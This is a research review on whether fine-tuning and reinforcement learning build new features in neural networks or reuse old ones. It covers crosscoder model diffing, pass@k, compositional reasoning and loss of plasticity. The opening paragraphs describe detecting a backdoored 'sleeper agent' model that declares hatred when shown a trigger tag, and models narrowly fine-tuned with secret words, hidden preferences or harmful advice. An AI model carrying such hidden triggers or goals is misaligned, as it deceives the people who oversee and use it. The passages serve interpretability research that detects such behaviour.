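An entry that turns sharply in the second step of both orders depends on both the new model and the new data. The researchers found 169 entries that turned by more than about 45 degrees in both. An AI model classified 12% of them as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen entries. Strengthening one of the 169 made the sleeper agent declare its hatred without the tag.

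*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes features that appear only with both the new model and the new data as likely products of fine-tuning. A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues suggests caution about this interpretation. When they replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pre-trained model, the judge flagged 17% of the selected entries, more than before. Most of these responded only to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. Testing whether strengthening an entry produces the behaviour therefore gives much better evidence than the list of changed entries. Even the entry that triggered the behaviour could be a new connection between old features for the tag and for hatred.

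*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a crosscoder designed for small changes like these. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for entries that are not shared, which have to predict the difference between the two models' activations. The researchers tried it on ten models narrowly fine-tuned to have false beliefs, a secret word, a hidden preference for cats or a tendency to give harmful advice. In all ten, they found an entry that changed the relevant behaviour when they strengthened or weakened it. Older crosscoders succeeded on at most six.

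They then tried the same directions in the models from before this narrow training. One direction came from a model trained on invented documents that advise preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected the advice, but accepted it when the researchers pushed its activations in this direction. Kassem and colleagues took a similar result for harmful advice as a sign that the capability was already present but inactive.

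This intervention shows that the original model's later layers could already respond to the direction. It doesn't show that the model could have activated the direction by itself, because the intervention bypasses the layers that would normally do so. Some of the specificity also seems to have come from fine-tuning, because the direction for preferring cats made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

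Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found changes without using a dictionary. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the differences across the texts. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write about the subject of its fine-tuning. With these results and five test prompts, an AI agent identified the broad subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent with 50 test prompts and no access to the activations did so for 39%.

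This shift occurs even on unrelated text, so it is not a feature, which has to track some property of the input. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every fine-tuning example had the same subject and the model could lower its loss by always leaning towards it. Undoing the shift made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

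Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Narrow fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning usually changes a model.

### How the methods can invent or hide new features

The first crosscoders used a penalty that can make shared features look exclusive. For each active entry, the penalty is proportional to

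$$f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Suppose a feature contributes a length $a$ to one model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs a length $c$. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimises $(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which gives $c = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the crosscoder reconstructs lengths of 0.8 and 0. The feature's entry therefore gets a perfect chat-only score, although the base model has the feature too.

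The same penalty also allows the crosscoder to split a shared feature into two entries, one for each model, because splitting doesn't change the total penalty. Minder and colleagues avoided both problems with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active entries and doesn't penalise their length. Under this rule, a split feature takes up two of the allowed entries instead of one.

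They also checked each chat-only entry by measuring how well its direction, once rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. In the example above, the best scale for the base model is 0.2 times that for the chat model, so the check would show that the feature is present in the base model too. Most chat-only entries from the older crosscoder failed the tests for chat-specificity, while most from the newer one passed. One of the tests allowed ratios up to 0.5, so an entry that passed could still be partly present in the base model.

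Other biases work against finding new features. An entry that both models use can reduce the error in both, while an exclusive entry helps with only one, so training tends to fill the limited dictionary with shared entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 2,048 known features, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more exclusive features but generally also produced more false ones. Dictionary size also matters. With 1,024 entries for 700 features, a toy model reported in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reproduced an apparent difference in how often shared and exclusive entries are active. The difference vanished with 4,096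 entries for 450 features.

A fixed dictionary avoids some of these problems but can hide new directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses dictionaries from the original model to describe how fine-tuning changed Gemma 3 1B. Any change in the entries' activity must come from the model, since the dictionary stays the same. But if the dictionary has one entry pointing east and another pointing north, it can reconstruct a new north-east feature without any error, and the new feature will look like two old ones active together.

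Even a real change of direction may mean nothing. Suppose that fine-tuning rotates all of a layer's activations, so that $h$ becomes $Rh$, and also changes the next layer's weights from $W$ to $WR^\top$. The next layer then receives

$$WR^\top R h = Wh$$

which is exactly what it received before. Every feature may point in a new direction, but the network still computes the same output. Bricken and colleagues name this kind of drift as a weakness of their method, and it is one reason to test a candidate feature by intervening on it.

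### A test for absent features

The choice of model matters more than better dictionaries for testing whether fine-tuning can build a feature the base model lacks, so better dictionaries alone won't settle the question. A chat model's pre-training data already includes apologies, refusals and false claims, so we would expect fine-tuning to reuse existing features even if it could easily build new ones. Similarly, the model fine-tuned on false baking advice had already been trained on text about cakes, ovens and temperatures.

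Adapting a text-only language model to images is a closer test of whether new features appear. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) starts with a dictionary of the text-only model's features, trains a new version on the adapted model and looks for entries that have changed and respond more to images than to text. But a language model already has features for cats and colours from its training text, and the images usually reach it through a separate network with its own pre-trained features.

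A cleaner test would control the pre-training data:

1. Pre-train two models from the same random weights on the same data, except that one never sees a chosen property. An invented grammatical rule would work well, because researchers could label every example and be sure that the rule was absent.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the filtered model on text that follows the rule, and another on the same amount of unrelated text. The second copy shows how much the activations drift in any fine-tuning.
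3. Train linear probes for the rule at every layer, before and after fine-tuning, and compare them with probes on the model that met the rule in pre-training.
4. Freeze the filtered model's original dictionary and add a few entries trained only on the error it leaves. Check whether these explain more in the copy that learned the rule than in the other copy, and repeat this with several dictionary sizes and random seeds.
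5. Remove each candidate feature from the activations and measure whether the model loses the rule but keeps its other abilities.

If the selection account is right, the additional entries should explain about the same amount in both copies, and removing a few old features that became active on the new text should stop the model from applying the rule. If fine-tuning instead built a new feature, the probes should fail at every layer before fine-tuning and succeed at some layer afterwards, and removing the direction they find should impair the model's use of the rule specifically. The probes are necessary because the original dictionary could approximate a new direction with a mixture of old ones.

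Researchers could also start with the pairs of filtered and unfiltered models from the medicine and biology studies, so they wouldn't have to pre-train their own. They would be less certain that the feature was absent, but they could test whether the same methods work on a real subject.

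## Can reinforcement learning add abilities that pre-training did not supply?

Reinforcement learning can make a language model reliable at problems it almost never solved before. In the experiments so far, these new abilities mostly combine skills the model already had. Training gets no useful signal from a problem if all of the model's own attempts fail, which can happen even when the model has every feature it needs.

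### Why the model has to succeed by chance first

As with LittleLearner, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model produces in its own attempts. An attempt typically earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a problem has only one correct solution, which the model produces with probability $p$. The expected reward is then $p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

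If a model produces the rewarded solution with probability $p$, the average signal from reinforcement learning is $p$ times as strong as the signal from supervised training on that solution, which follows $\nabla \log p$. If the solution is a single yes or no and the model guesses, $p$ is 0.5 and the signal is half as strong. If the solution has 20 steps and the model has a one in ten chance of guessing each, $p$ is $10^{-20}$, and the model would not get a reward in any realistic number of attempts.

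Rare rewards and missing features are different problems. A model can lack the feature that determines a yes-or-no answer and still be rewarded half the time by guessing. If a task takes 20 correct steps, a model may never be rewarded even though it has all the right features.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

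$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is 3.9 and that of each failure is −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, the algorithm sets every advantage to zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems just beyond a model's ability are therefore the ones that teach it least. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the shortage of rewards as particularly severe when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning.

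Training on easier problems can still help with the harder ones, because the same weights serve both.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers detect rare successes with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$, as in the calculation for LittleLearner's 16 attempts.

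Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. After training, it solves the first problem in 80% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Pass@1 has risen to 40%, but pass@256 has fallen to 61%. The model is much more useful if it gets a single attempt, but it will now usually fail to solve the second problem even with 256 attempts.

A higher pass@256 after training means that the model can now find solutions that used to be very rare, but it does not show that they were impossible before. A problem that remains unsolved after 256 attempts could still have a success rate of about 1%, and a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

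Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k scores. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Pass@k measures only whether answers are correct, so it can't show whether a model has learned a new feature or a new use of old ones.

### The case for reweighting

On one view, reinforcement learning only raises the probability of solutions that the model could already produce. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews the main evidence for this view. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models often caught up when both had many attempts. Zhao and colleagues controlled the pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning concentrated a model's output on patterns it had learned from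 those data. Cai and colleagues similarly found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems.

But reweighting can look like a new ability suddenly appearing. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply 50 numbers, each either +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples included the step-by-step calculation, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than 10 million examples, the model's most probable answer was still no better than chance. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% almost immediately.

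The model had already learned to write correct step-by-step solutions, but it did so in only a quarter of its attempts. When it gave a short answer, it guessed and was right half the time. Let $p$ be the share of long solutions, and suppose that each round of training keeps only the correct attempts. The share after that round is

$$\frac{p}{p+\frac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Reinforcement learning raises the share of long-form outputs from 25% to 40% in one round, and to 57% in the next. Once the share passes one third, the long form becomes the model's most probable output. Reaching that point would take six rounds from a starting share of 1%, but it would never happen from zero. Tsilivis and colleagues also found a failure in multiplying seven-digit numbers when only 10% of the examples showed the steps. The model did not learn the long solutions in pre-training, and reinforcement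 learning could not make up for that.

In the successful runs, the model gained an ability apparently without learning the feature that had seemed to be missing, which was computing the product of 50 numbers in one step. Writing out the intermediate results made that feature unnecessary.

### The case for new combinations

The best evidence against pure reweighting comes from tasks where researchers know which skills a model has practised. Qu's review cites a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld combinations such as $f(g(x))$. The models learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the ability carried over to new settings. The review also reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pre-training and improved their success rates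 both on the first attempt and over many attempts.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, extended the task used by Yuan and colleagues. After supervised training on sequences of three text operations, their model solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 14.8% when it used single operations and to 42.6% when it used three-step sequences. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that practising skills separately does not reliably help models combine them.

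These results go beyond repeating solutions from the training data. But the theory of Kong and colleagues, like the reweighting account, requires that the model already take the useful step in some of its attempts.

### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled pre-training. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that specify which quantities depend on which others. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same diagram can become a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. They pre-trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems and solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a solution as correct only if every required step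 and the final answer were right.

For a model pre-trained on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems in that range but not pass@128, as the reweighting view predicts. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the pre-training range by up to 42 points. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, rewards hardly increased.

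The researchers then varied the share of mid-depth problems (roughly 7 to 10 operations) in the pre-training data. They always used problems with 11 to 14 operations for reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 most, by more than 22 points, when mid-depth problems made up 20% of the pre-training data. With almost no mid-depth problems, the models received few additional rewards. With more than 20%, the gain was smaller because the models were already better before reinforcement learning, although their final results were higher.

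Another experiment varied how often one kind of story, the school problem, appeared in pre-training. The pre-training data contained zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems, which had two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every level of difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models did not learn to solve harder school problems. At 1%, they learned to solve school problems with as many as 20 operations.

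Even 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, so this was a large number of examples. But 1% is not a general threshold. In a further experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pre-training but covered every difficulty, and reinforcement learning then improved performance on them substantially, even when it used only zoo problems. The content of the examples evidently matters as well as their number.

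Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides of the dispute studied problems of different difficulty. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems that it already solves fairly often, but extends what it can do when it trains on problems that it solves only occasionally. This explains much of the disagreement, though whether a problem counts as "occasionally" solved depends on how many attempts the training run allows.

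### Every skill but no solution

Qu distinguishes between having the component skills and being able to produce a complete solution. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem requires two to four operations and includes both F and G.

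Qu used supervised training to prepare different versions of three small language models, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. The table shows pass@64 in per cent, before and after.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
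| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts per problem. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The two Qwen models had no successful attempts to learn from, so they did not improve even though they could perform F and G separately.

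Tests of single skills can also mislead. The models trained on 300 combined examples, but not on G separately, almost never performed G correctly by itself. Yet they used it in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning made those solutions more common. Qu therefore does not claim that measuring the component skills predicts the result better than counting complete solutions does.

In larger models too, a few written solutions can help where a model's own attempts alone fail. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that the models rarely or never solved, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. Such a small set of solutions seems unlikely to have built many new features. It more likely helped the models use features they already had. But the method also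 selected training problems by difficulty, which may account for some of the gain.

### Does any experiment involve an absent feature?

Most of these experiments test new combinations. Zhang and colleagues' longer word problems use the same four arithmetic operations as the shorter ones. Qu's models had been pre-trained on ordinary text and could presumably add digits before they learned G, so they probably lacked only the link between the name and the operation.

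In one comparison, Kong and colleagues left four of the 24 operations out of supervised training but included them in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on new three-step problems reached 36%, compared with 55% when supervised training had covered every operation. They did not report accuracy separately for the four omitted operations, so the model may have learned them poorly or not at all.

The word problems about schools are the closest test in a language model. With no exposure, the model had never processed many of the words in these problems and probably lacked features for them. But pre-training teaches a model to give a very low probability to words that never appear, so the model may have failed because it hardly ever wrote the words a solution needed, rather than because it could not form the features. In the two-weight model, by contrast, weight decay weakened features that were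 too rare. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same language model on written solutions to problems about schools. If it learned quickly, the main obstacle would have been the lack of rewarded attempts.

A robotics result is a possible counterexample to the selection account. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, pre-trained a controller for a simulated robot arm and hand to pick up simple objects and move them into a given position. When tested on inserting a peg into a hole, the controller succeeded in 0% of attempts with one robot and 0.7% with another, because pre-training had included no contact with a receptacle. Further reinforcement learning taught it to insert pegs. The controller also received new inputs at this stage, including contact forces, and any features that depend on them must have formed after pre-training.

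The robot's controller could already bring the peg close to the hole, so small variations in movement may have been enough to get it in. By contrast, a mathematical solution with one wrong step usually earns no reward. The robot may also have adapted its old movements, so its success does not show that it relied on the new inputs.

Yes-or-no questions would give a cleaner test. Researchers could reuse the model proposed earlier, whose pre-training leaves out an invented grammatical rule, and reward it for judging correctly whether sentences follow the rule. Guessing would earn a reward half the time, so a lack of rewarded attempts could not explain a failure to learn. Supervised training on the same questions would show how hard the rule is to learn when the model receives the answers.

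### Would larger models face the same limits?

The exposure experiments used models with 100 million parameters, and Qu's models had between one and two billion. Developers can run reinforcement learning on much larger models with far more attempts, but the number of unknown steps a model can guess grows slowly with the number of attempts. The runs of Zhang and colleagues involved about 1.2 million attempts. A run with a thousand times as many could find solutions a thousand times rarer. If a model has a one in ten chance of guessing each step it doesn't know, those solutions would contain only three more unknown steps.

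Making each step more reliable greatly raises the chance of completing a long solution. If each step succeeds half the time, a 20-step solution succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. Larger models with broader pre-training may therefore earn rewards on problems where small ones earn none, as long as pre-training gave them some ability at every step. Models of any size should need some successful attempts, but there is little reason to expect the 1% and 20% shares from these experiments to apply to larger models.

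Broader pre-training also makes it harder to tell whether reinforcement learning created a missing feature or taught the model to use one it already had. Filtering LittleLearner's pre-training data removes much of this uncertainty, but the model probably had too little practice on material above its school level for a clear test.

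## Is the feature missing, or has the network become harder to train?

Long training can reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data of any kind. Some pre-trained networks learn worse than newly initialized ones even when their earlier training data lacked nothing, so slow fine-tuning alone doesn't show that a feature was missing. In language models, the best-documented harm from very long pre-training is that fine-tuning destroys more of the model's old abilities. This is a different problem from failing to learn new ones.

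If the selection account is right, a pre-trained network should have difficulty learning features it lacks but easily learn tasks that use the features it has. If the network has lost plasticity, it should learn everything less well, and longer pre-training should make this worse. The filtering studies on medicine and biology don't fully separate these explanations, because a model first trained on the subject after pre-training may have lost plasticity as well as lacking features.

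### Worse learning with nothing absent

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of an image dataset and then on the whole dataset. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Because the split was random, any feature that was useful in the second half was also useful in the first. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen images for an 18-layer ResNet and for logistic regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layer, both trained with one common optimiser.

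| | ResNet, random start | ResNet, warm start | Logistic regression, random start | Logistic regression, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| House numbers | 93.6 | 93.5 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

The warm-started ResNets did clearly worse on two of the three datasets, although in the CIFAR-10 runs they fitted the training data just as well. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to hurt performance. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones. Their final weights were also only weakly correlated with their warm-start weights, so they had apparently lost most of what they learned in the first round.

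This experiment rules out absent features as the cause, but not features that the network failed to learn. A network that memorised the unusual pictures in the first half may not have learned the features that would have explained them, as in the example of wheels and headlights.

In *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?*, Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021) varied the length of pre-training. They trained image networks for 200 passes on one group of classes, such as the living things in CIFAR-100, and saved a copy every ten passes. They gave each copy a new final layer and fine-tuned it on other classes, usually with ten pictures per class. On CIFAR-100, the copy that was best at the original task was not the best starting point for the new one.

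The networks also had to relearn the original task from ten pictures per class. The copy that had been most accurate on this task now learned it worse than a network with random weights. Missing features can't explain this failure, because the copy's features had been good enough for that accuracy on the same classes. A linear probe on the frozen network would have shown whether the features were still usable at the start of fine-tuning. If they were, the first fine-tuning steps probably destroyed them.

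Another experiment separated the amount of training from the variety of the data. When the researchers cut the pre-training set from 500 pictures per class to 50, long pre-training no longer hurt. When they repeated each of the 50 pictures ten times per pass, the harm returned, although this added no new pictures. The harm mattered less as the fine-tuning set grew from 10 to 250 pictures per class.

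Much of the research on plasticity comes from continual learning, in which a network learns many tasks in a row. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including Dohare and colleagues (2024), showing that image networks become worse at learning new data after repeated rounds of training. If the tasks come in random order, the later ones should contain no more unfamiliar features than the earlier ones, so growing difficulty suggests that the network has lost plasticity.

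Hernandez and colleagues (2021) used the word "ossification" for a related effect in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. When Python code was plentiful, small models pretrained on English text could end up worse at code than models trained on code from random weights. Code differs greatly from English, so this result fits either explanation.

### Causes and remedies

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and lists several suspected causes of lost plasticity, including inactive units, large weights and a sharply curved loss.

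If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is negative for every training input, its incoming weights get no gradient, so training can't revive the unit. As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues found the less useful parts of the network during training and gave them new random weights. If the network lacks a feature, a reset unit's new weights might also happen to overlap with it. The unused unit in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem was small but, unlike an inactive unit, still received a gradient.

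A unit with large weights can take much longer to turn towards a new feature, because a training step of the same size changes the direction of its weights less. For example, a step of 0.1 at right angles to the current weights turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.57 degrees.

Ash and Adams closed the gap in their experiments with a method called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it replaces every weight $\theta_i$ with

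$$\lambda\theta_i + p_i$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $p_i$ is a small random number. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) uses a similar version that shrinks the weights to 40% of their size and adds a tenth of a fresh random initialisation.

Shrinking the weights keeps much of what the network has learned. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^L$. The class with the highest score stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. For example, if a three-layer network correctly classifies a two-class example with a margin of $m = 7$, multiplying its weights by $\lambda = 0.4$ reduces the margin to $7 \times 0.4^3 = 0.45$ and raises the error signal $1/(1+e^m)$ from 0.0009 to 0.39.

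This may explain another measurement by Ash and Adams. In warm-started networks, new examples produced much larger gradients than old ones, and shrink and perturb reduced the difference.

If shrink and perturb helped a network learn an absent feature, the reason would still be unclear, because the method has several effects. Shrinking the weights makes their direction easier to change, adding random numbers gives them new initial overlaps with the feature, and lowering the network's confidence leaves more error for training a neglected feature. To find out whether the method had restored plasticity or made up for the missing feature, researchers would have to apply it both to a network that lacks the feature and to one that has it. If both then learned faster by the same factor, the method would have restored plasticity, but lacking the feature would still slow learning by the same proportion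 as before. Unit resetting needs the same comparison.

### Long pre-training makes language models forget more

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copy pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it did 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% worse on a set of science questions. The researchers call this reversal "catastrophic overtraining".

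They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model may not have been trained long enough for its size. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for that model, compared with about 3,000 for the small one.

The title of their paper suggests that overtrained models have trouble learning, but most of the evidence is about forgetting. When they taught OLMo-1B to work with images, longer pre-training kept improving its scores on image tasks while its scores on some language tasks fell. They also pre-trained models with 30 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on six tasks. With the learning rate tuned, very long pre-training eventually worsened results on two of the six tasks, both text classification. It also worsened the models' predictions of ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six.

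Their theory shows how longer pre-training can leave a network better at the new task after fine-tuning but worse at the old one. It uses a two-layer linear network much like the one Feng and colleagues analysed, in which each feature grows independently. Suppose a feature should have strength 1 in the pre-training task and 3 in the new task. If pre-training stops before the network learns the feature, its strength stays at zero throughout fine-tuning in the idealised theory. The squared error is then 1 on the old task and 9 on the new one. If the network learns the feature during longer pre-training, fine-tuning raises its strength from 1 to 3, and the error is 4 on the old task and 0 on the new one.

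The increase in forgetting seems to come from greater sensitivity to changes in the weights. Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of their small models, and the noise did more damage the longer a model had been pre-trained. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe this with a second-order approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the pre-training data rises by about

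$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\kappa$$

where $\kappa$, the sharpness, is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the change. If longer pre-training makes $\kappa$ four times as large, fine-tuning can move the weights only half as far for the same amount of forgetting.

A developer who wants to preserve a model's old abilities has to use smaller steps in fine-tuning, so the model learns less from the new data. This could look like lost plasticity. The limit on step size would probably matter most for features the model lacks, if building a new feature requires a larger change to the weights than adjusting an existing one.

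Sharpness depends on the learning rate. For a loss of $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta h$. Training is stable only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$, so halving the learning rate lets the network settle where the loss is twice as sharply curved. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated the sharpness of two public language models whose learning rate had stayed constant for most of pre-training and then fallen. Sharpness hardly changed until the learning rate began to fall, and then rose steeply. Forgetting in fine-tuning rose at the same point in one of the models, SmolLM3-3B.

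They acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove that the lower learning rate was the cause. Gutstein and colleagues had postponed the drops in the learning rate in an image network, and the declines in later learning were delayed too. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero at the end of each of their small runs, and the models with longer pre-training were still more sensitive.

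Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones, which would make overtraining almost the opposite of losing plasticity. But they measured success on the new task only by the loss on the fine-tuning data, so they don't show that overtrained models learn anything that generalises better.

Watts and colleagues tested whether a flatter loss reduces forgetting. They used Sharpness-Aware Minimization, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. They pre-trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on code. They compared models that had reached the same loss on code, so the results don't reflect differences in how well the models learned it. The loss on the pre-training data rose by 0.1 with Sharpness-Aware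 Minimization and by 0.5 with the usual optimiser. Higher learning rates in pre-training and a shorter final decay of the learning rate also reduced forgetting.

They then applied the method to the last 50 billion tokens of training for a billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion. The method reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% after fine-tuning on three datasets but brought no improvement on a fourth, a music dataset.

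Han and colleagues measured learning more directly. They pre-trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them and tested them on the fine-tuning tasks. Weight decay above the usual 0.1 gave better results across twelve tasks. In a billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay to 0.3 increased the pre-training loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

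This seems to conflict with the two-weight model, where weight decay delays the learning of an absent feature. But Han and colleagues' tasks, such as mathematical reasoning and medical questions, probably relied mostly on features from pre-training. Linear probes for sentiment and news topics were also more accurate in the models with stronger decay, so those models may have started with better features rather than being better at learning. Stronger weight decay could help with features from pre-training and still make absent ones harder to learn.

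### How to separate the two explanations

An experiment could independently vary the length of pre-training and whether the pre-training data contains the feature. Researchers could again use an invented grammatical rule and pre-train four models, each for a short or long time and with or without text that follows the rule. They would then fine-tune all four to answer with a code word whenever a sentence follows the rule. Every model would have to learn when to use the code word, but the two that never saw the rule in pre-training would also have to learn the rule itself.

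The table shows the possible results, using made-up numbers of fine-tuning examples. In this example, leaving the rule out of pre-training multiplies the number of examples needed by ten, and long pre-training multiplies it by three.

| What makes learning harder | Rule present, short | Rule present, long | Rule absent, short | Rule absent, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of the rule | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
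| Lost plasticity | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Both, independently | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Absence, and more so after long pre-training | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The two-weight model predicts the last row, because weight decay shrinks a feature absent from the pre-training data for as long as pre-training continues. Networks trained from random weights would provide the baseline.

Each pre-training run needs its own decay to the same final learning rate, since a checkpoint saved midway through a long run would still have a high learning rate. The researchers would have to tune the fine-tuning learning rate for every model and measure learning separately from forgetting. They would also need linear probes to confirm that both models trained on the rule had learned it.

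An older experiment on images comes close to this design. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network first on altered CIFAR-10 pictures and then for 160 passes on the normal ones. They varied the length of the first stage and the kind of alteration. One alteration blurred the pictures by shrinking them from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, which removed the fine detail. Another turned the pictures upside down, which preserved edges and textures.

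When the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on normal pictures. Upside-down pictures and shuffled class names did no lasting harm, however long the first stage was. A general loss of plasticity should have appeared in these cases too, so the result resembles the last row of the table. The researchers call the early stage in which blur does lasting damage a critical period, by analogy with how sight develops in animals. A falling learning rate doesn't explain the lasting damage, because a similar pattern appeared with a constant rate.

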